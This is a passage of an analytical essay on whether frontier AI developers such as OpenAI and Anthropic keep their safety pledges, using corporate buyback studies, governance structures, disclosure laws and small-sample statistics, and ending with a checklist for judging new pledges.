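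A company that scored zero may still have protected its models. As the study acknowledges, only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, so a company could have carried out the other seven without publishing anything. Public disclosure is an especially poor measure of security because publishing details can help attackers. If two developers protect their models equally well but only one describes its precautions, the other scores zero.

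The opposite error is also possible, because a company can make a weak test sound impressive. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI wrote that government institutes in the US and Britain and several private evaluators had tested its models, and that assessors had received early versions of its o3 model. OpenAI has also listed the areas that outside tests of GPT-5 covered, including deception and cyberattacks. Other organizations can contradict such statements if they are false. The statements show that testing took place, but not whether the testers had enough time or whether a bad result would have delayed the release.

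The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, used the survey in its July 2025 safety index, in which a panel of experts graded seven companies. Anthropic got the best grade, a C+, OpenAI got a C, and Google DeepMind got a C−. Meta and xAI each got a D, and the Chinese developers Zhipu and DeepSeek failed. The grades cover safety practice in general, so a company that promised little and did little would get a low grade without having broken a pledge. The index therefore can't replace a record of individual promises.

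Each assessment covers only part of what a developer has promised, so a developer can score high despite serious doubts about a promise that was left out. OpenAI came first in the White House study, which did not count its 20 percent pledge because the pledge was not among the 2023 commitments. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, assessed a different set of 20 promises, which OpenAI made as concessions to two state attorneys general in order to restructure.

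Evaluators with inside access can check more than published statements. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, drew on a draft of Anthropic's internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and a version of the report that included five passages missing from the public one. This method is too slow for scoring 16 companies on 30 indicators, and it depends on the developer's cooperation. But an evaluator could settle whether OpenAI has set aside 20 percent of its 2023 computing power for safety if the company let it see the allocation records.

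## Which predictors apply to frontier AI developers

The corporate studies linked unexecuted programs to chief executive power, ties to other firms, past practice, resources and scrutiny. All of these are worth checking at an AI developer, but their effects can differ there. A powerful chief executive may protect a pledge she believes in, and a developer with plenty of cash may still be short of computing power. Scrutiny is the predictor most likely to work as it did for buybacks. There are too few developers to test any of these predictors properly.

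### Power over the board

Powerful chief executives could keep cash that their boards had agreed to return to shareholders. Similarly, an AI developer's chief executive could leave a safety pledge unfulfilled if it would delay a product and nobody could overrule them. The largest American developers differ in who can overrule the chief executive.

| Developer | Who controls the board | Main check on the chief executive |
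|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes every director | The Foundation's safety committee can halt a release |
| Anthropic | A trust elects four of seven directors, and the founders can choose the other three | The trust can replace the board's majority |
| Google | Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half the votes at its parent, Alphabet | The founders can outvote Sundar Pichai, the chief executive |
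| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, holds most of the votes | None that he can't outvote |
| xAI | Elon Musk holds most of the votes at its parent, SpaceX | None that he can't outvote |

*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Anthropic's arrangement with those of Meta and SpaceX, but no one person controls the vote at Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, its seven founders jointly hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each founder gets one vote on how to use that block. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president, therefore have two of the seven votes.

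The founders' block does not extend to the board majority, which the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects. The trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. It can't dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but it can replace the directors who could. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. The founders also helped select the first trustees. It is also unclear who would decide whether to release a dangerous model. In *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, Stokel-Walker (2026) quotes the law scholar Kevin Frazier, who had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board on such questions.

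OpenAI's rules are clearer on this point. Altman or someone he designates normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release, but the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. There is now a little such evidence. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no resistance, according to Not For Private Gain. He did not disclose when or why the committee made these requests.

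Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would be overruling themselves. Delaware's attorney general required that, within a year of the restructuring, at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, not sit on the company's board (WGMD, *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*). OpenAI appears to have met this condition about seven weeks early, when the alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board in September 2026. He attends the company's board meetings only as a nonvoting observer.

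The power index from the buyback study would not capture most of this. One of its four measures was the share of directors who joined after the chief executive. *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) found that boards monitor less as this share rises. The share is high at Anthropic because Amodei has led the company since its founding, so every director from outside the founding team joined after him. At OpenAI, six of the seven independent directors listed in OpenAI's *Our structure* joined after Altman became chief executive in 2019. Zuckerberg and Musk would score about as high. Pichai would score lower because Google's founders, Page and Brin, were on the board before him, but that is little evidence of whether they would enforce a safety pledge.

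Directors' stock ownership is another measure whose effect could be reversed at an AI developer. Directors who owned stock counted as a check on the chief executive because they gained when the company returned cash to shareholders. But a costly safety pledge may lower the value of their shares, at least for a while, so large shareholdings could make directors less willing to enforce it.

### Whether the powerful person wants the pledge kept

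A founder committed to safety could use her power to keep a pledge in force when investors object, just as German banks that favored shareholder value helped bring it about. On the day of Anthropic's listing, Amodei promised that the company would not rush to train or release its models, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident of their safety. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that he also said the company would not give in to business or political pressure. That is easier to promise because the share structure prevents public shareholders from voting him out.

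Other evidence is less reassuring. Anthropic's leaders were largely the same when it dropped its earlier promise to pause as when it made the promise. Mowshowitz concludes from the October filing that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators but will not slow frontier development on its own. The two statements are consistent if Anthropic means to delay an unsafe model of its own but not to hold back a safe one while rivals advance. Outsiders would struggle to tell which kind of model Anthropic was holding back.

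OpenAI's position is similar. Inc. Russia, relaying a report by The Information, writes that Altman told employees OpenAI must not currently give ground to rivals. He may sincerely want safer development and still break a pledge that would put OpenAI behind. Earlier decisions in which keeping a pledge would hurt the company are therefore better evidence of what a leader wants than the wording of the next announcement. OpenAI's training pauses are some evidence that its leaders want safer development, even though the company had its own reasons to stop.

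Directors' legal duties may affect whether a company keeps a safety pledge when its leaders waver. OpenAI's directors must consider only its mission when they make safety and security decisions, while Anthropic's must balance its public benefit purpose with the interests of shareholders and the people its conduct affects. On paper, this gives OpenAI's directors less room to put profit ahead of a pledge, but outsiders can't see how either board applies its duty.

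### Ties between developers

Board ties seem to have mattered for buybacks because shared directors could tell one company that another had neglected its program and gone unpunished. This effect is probably weak among AI developers. US antitrust law generally prevents competitors from sharing directors, and journalists report broken pledges so widely that executives don't need a private source. If all developers already know about broken pledges, board ties can't explain why only some developers keep theirs.

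The original result may not hold even for ordinary companies today. A study that revisited three classic findings on shared directors found that they no longer held, and that American boards had become less connected after recruiting practices changed in the 2000s (abstract reproduced in National Affairs' *Principals and agents*).

AI developers have other ties. Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia all bought shares in Anthropic when it went public, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Microsoft and Nvidia have also invested in OpenAI. Anthropic's strategic partners mainly hold non-voting shares, so any influence probably comes through money, chips and cloud contracts. Staff moves could make developers either more or less likely to carry out their pledges. A safety researcher who has watched one employer refuse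 her team chips may insist on a guarantee from the next, while an executive may have learned that the refusal had few consequences.

Industry bodies could help developers agree on what a pledge requires. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are setting up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI but have not settled key questions, and that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang oppose this kind of regulation. Membership would be easy to record, but it would be a useful predictor only if members kept more of their pledges after joining than before.

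### Whether one broken pledge predicts the next

A company's past neglect may predict more of the same because its managers have learned that neglect has few consequences, or because the original obstacles remain. Both explanations could apply to AI developers. OpenAI said that it would update its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities, before any model reached the critical level. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI classed its Astra model as critical in cybersecurity without making that update. An observer might have expected this from the earlier dispute over computing power for OpenAI's alignment team.

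Two episodes at one company are weak evidence of a habit, though, and it is unclear whether most older pledges were kept. The scoring method can determine the result. Suppose a kept pledge earns 1 point, a partly kept pledge earns 0.5, and a broken or withdrawn pledge earns 0. If we exclude pledges that are not yet due or that outsiders can't verify, OpenAI scores 83 percent because it kept two training pauses and partly kept its promise on evaluators. Anthropic scores 25 percent because it withdrew one pledge and partly kept another.

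The pauses were already under way or about to start when OpenAI announced them, so one could reasonably leave them out. If one also counts the computing power pledge as broken, based on press reports, and adds the missed framework update, OpenAI's score falls to 17 percent. Anthropic's stays at 25 percent, which is now higher than OpenAI's. Anyone who wants to use past practice as a predictor should settle these counting rules before calculating a score.

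### Money, computing power and staff

Leading developers could not credibly blame a lack of money for failing to carry out their safety pledges. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic had third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion and held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Its planned investment in evaluation averages $200 million a year, about 0.3 percent of its annualized third-quarter revenue.

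Anthropic had committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. A developer that has paid for chips wants to use them, and a team that needs a tenth of them for safety research competes with products that earn money. A halt that left everything Anthropic pays for in those 12 months unused for two weeks would waste about $2.7 billion. A pause in training alone would cost less, since the company could use some of the chips to serve customers.

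Specialist staff may be scarcer still. The Safety and Security Committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation had hired anyone to help them oversee the company, although it had hired people to make grants. The restructuring agreements require OpenAI to give the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably needs, so a shortage that lasts for years would reflect a choice, even though it could look like capacity-constrained failure.

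Resources should therefore be measured in the form the pledge uses. For a research pledge, that is how many of the safety team's requests for chips the company granted. For an oversight pledge, it is the number of qualified people and the hours they have. More of either should make a pledge easier to keep, but higher revenue can make it harder, because a fast-growing business finds profitable uses for its spare chips.

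### What outsiders can check in December 2026

Companies bought back more stock after analysts asked about their purchases, which is the best reason to expect scrutiny to matter for AI developers too. Scrutiny can work only if someone can see whether the developer has acted. The law now helps, although much of what developers must disclose goes to regulators, not the public.

| Law | In force in December 2026 | Still to come |
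|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission can demand documents, test general-purpose models and fine their developers | Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply |
| California's SB 53 | Since January 1, 2026, large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, report on new models and tell the state about serious incidents | The state's annual summaries of incidents begin in 2027 |
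| New York's RAISE Act | The main duties do not yet apply | From January 1, 2027, large developers must report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours |

California's law is the most useful for judging pledges. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, which makes it harder to drop a promise quietly. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But the law does not require an independent audit, so outsiders often must rely on the developer's own description of what it did.

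The law can also encourage developers to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. Not For Private Gain compared it with the older Preparedness Framework and found it weaker. The new framework omits the promise to stop developing a model that reaches the critical level, and it mostly covers models released to outside users. Under it, OpenAI "may solicit" outside input, while the older framework commits the company to working with third parties on tests. OpenAI keeps both frameworks, but it clearly faces penalties only for breaching the new one. Similarly, American companies announced fewer and smaller buybacks once they had to disclose their purchases.

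Embedded evaluators can see information that these laws let developers keep private, but they need each developer's agreement, and no evaluator has access at every company. One could measure monitoring by counting how many of a developer's pledges an outsider could verify without its permission. For example, an outsider could easily verify a pledge to publish a framework but would struggle to verify one about internal computing power.

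### Who rewards a pledge

Executives have less reason to carry out a program if they are rewarded when they announce it. Anthropic's shares rose more than 34 percent on the day Amodei promised not to bend to pressure, but the rise can't be read as a reward for the promise, because the shares were trading for the first time and investors were also considering the company's growth. The company had warned them in its filing that its mission might lead it to delay or give up opportunities. Unlike shareholders waiting for a buyback, some investors may therefore prefer that the company not keep such a pledge.

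Employees are better placed to notice inaction. They may have joined because of a pledge, and they can see whether a team gets the chips it was promised. They can also have influence, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023 when they helped to bring Altman back four days after the board fired him. But employees own shares too, and confidentiality rules may stop them from telling anyone else what they see. Customers have more reason to check whether a product works than whether its maker has kept a research budget.

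Governments gave OpenAI the clearest reward for making commitments. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose its restructuring after it made 20 concessions. They can hold OpenAI to those concessions, and Delaware gets advance notice of significant changes in governance, but both states had less to bargain with after they let the restructuring go ahead. A voluntary pledge may also persuade legislators that they don't need to act, much as Westphal and Zajac found that unused incentive plans made board reform less likely. Campaign groups track whether developers keep their pledges, but they have no reward to withhold from those that don't.

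### Why six developers are too few

The buyback study drew on 2,720 yearly observations and still found only a small effect for chief executive power. Adding one more company to the five developers above would give six. A researcher could rank them by power and by how well they keep pledges, then calculate Spearman's rank correlation:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

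With six companies, a Spearman rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5 percent level, and hardly any real influence on companies is that strong. The correlation equals 1 minus one thirty-fifth of the sum of squared rank differences. Of the 720 possible orders of six companies, 12 have a correlation of about 0.89 or higher with a fixed ranking: the identical order, five that swap one pair of neighbors, and six that swap two separate pairs of neighbors. A two-tailed test also counts the 12 that are equally close to the reverse order, so chance alone would produce a result this strong 3.3 percent of the time. Chance would produce a correlation at least as strong as the next lower value, 0.83, 5.8 percent of the time.

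The correlation between power and purchases in the buyback data was −0.22. A researcher would need about 160 developers to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation that size, and roughly 10,000 to have the same chance of detecting the much smaller effect that the study's main model implies. Testing several predictors makes false positives more likely. If seven predictors were unrelated to one another and none mattered, the chance that at least one would pass the test would still be about one in five.

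Counting pledges instead of companies would give more observations, but they wouldn't be independent. Six developers with 20 pledges each would give 120 observations, but the same person controls the votes at Meta for all 20 of Meta's pledges. Changes within a developer would be more informative, for example whether OpenAI's safety committee asks for more delays now that Christiano has joined it. Other things will change at the same time, so even this would support only a modest conclusion.

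### Ranking OpenAI and Anthropic

With only two developers, the result depends almost entirely on the choice of measures. Each row of this table offers two defensible ones.

| Predictor | A measure that favors OpenAI | A measure that favors Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Power | A committee has explicit authority to halt releases | Trustees with no financial interest elect the board majority |
| The leader's wishes | Costly training pauses in 2026 | A public promise to take as long as necessary |
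| Past practice | Score with the training pauses included | Score without the pauses, counting disputed and missed pledges |
| Monitoring | Four named outside assessors, against three | Employee-like access for one assessor |

Ties and resources don't distinguish the two developers, because they share investors and both want more computing power than they have. Taken together, the measures in the middle column predict that OpenAI will keep more of its next pledges than the other developer, while those in the right-hand column predict the opposite. A mix of measures from both columns could predict no difference.

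An action that requires a company to give something up is better evidence than a speech, and one assessor who is free to widen an investigation may learn more than several with narrow tasks. Different companies do better on these two measures. The available evidence does not support a firm ranking, and anyone who publishes one should state which measures they chose and whether another reasonable set would reverse it.

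### Where the comparison fails, and where it holds

The most serious objection to using the corporate studies is that keeping an AI safety pledge can help competitors. A company that buys back its own shares gives its rivals no obvious advantage, but one that pauses training may fall behind. An executive who breaks a pledge for this reason may sincerely believe, as Anthropic argued when it dropped its pledge to pause, that pausing while others continued would make the world less safe. The corporate studies include no equivalent motive, so a predictor based on self-interest could be wrong about such an executive.

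Safety pledges can also threaten a developer's main product. Westphal and Zajac note that buyback plans do not directly concern an organization's technical core, the work it exists to do. A pledge not to train or release a model does concern that core, so the pressure to break it may be much stronger, and the size of the buyback effects can't be used to predict how often developers will break their pledges. Experts also disagree about which safeguards are enough, so some broken pledges may result from honest confusion.

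Still, the conditions that made decoupling attractive in the corporate studies also apply to frontier AI developers. Outsiders want a policy, the people in charge would lose money or freedom by carrying it out, and few of those outsiders can check the result. Competition increases what the people in charge would lose. Westphal and Zajac also treat neglect of policies that affect core work as a more extreme form of the same behavior, so they did not think their theory was limited to finance. The developers' record roughly fits this. Most of the companies that promised to publish a safety framework did so, but pledges that would have taken computing power or time from their main business have been kept less often, apart from pauses that followed an accident.

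The comparison therefore gives good reason to ask who bears the burden of a pledge and who can check whether it is kept, but no basis for estimating how likely a particular developer is to keep it.

### Judging a new pledge on the day it is announced

Christiano (2026) argues in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that people should judge all AI developers by behavior and results that outsiders can verify. On the day a developer announces a pledge, there is no behavior to judge yet, but observers can write down what to look for. The checklist below uses Amodei's listing-day promise to pace training and deployment as an example.

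1. What exactly will the developer do or not do? Amodei promised to take as long as necessary but named no model, delay or quantity.
2. When is the pledge due, or what event triggers it? There is no deadline, and the trigger is a lack of confidence in a system's safety.
3. Who decides whether that event has happened? Anthropic does, unless it gives an outside evaluator a say.
4. What would count as breaking it? One clear case would be releasing a model after an evaluator with full access had warned that its safeguards were inadequate.
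5. What will it cost, and in which resource? It would cost time and computing power, and possibly Anthropic's position against its rivals.
6. Who could overrule the chief executive, and do they want the pledge kept? The trust could replace most of the board, but it has no stated power over individual releases.
7. What happened to the developer's last pledge of this kind? Anthropic withdrew it in February 2026.
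8. Is the pledge in a document that the law makes binding? A speech is not a safety framework under SB 53, so check whether the next version of Anthropic's framework includes it.
9. Who can see whether the developer acts? METR can see a good deal and publish its findings, subject to narrow redactions.
10. Who rewards the pledge today, and will they check later? Investors, staff and governments may all welcome it, so name one person or group who will look again.
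11. When will the first count take place? Since Amodei gave no date, an observer should choose one now, such as Anthropic's next major release or November 19, 2027, whichever comes first.
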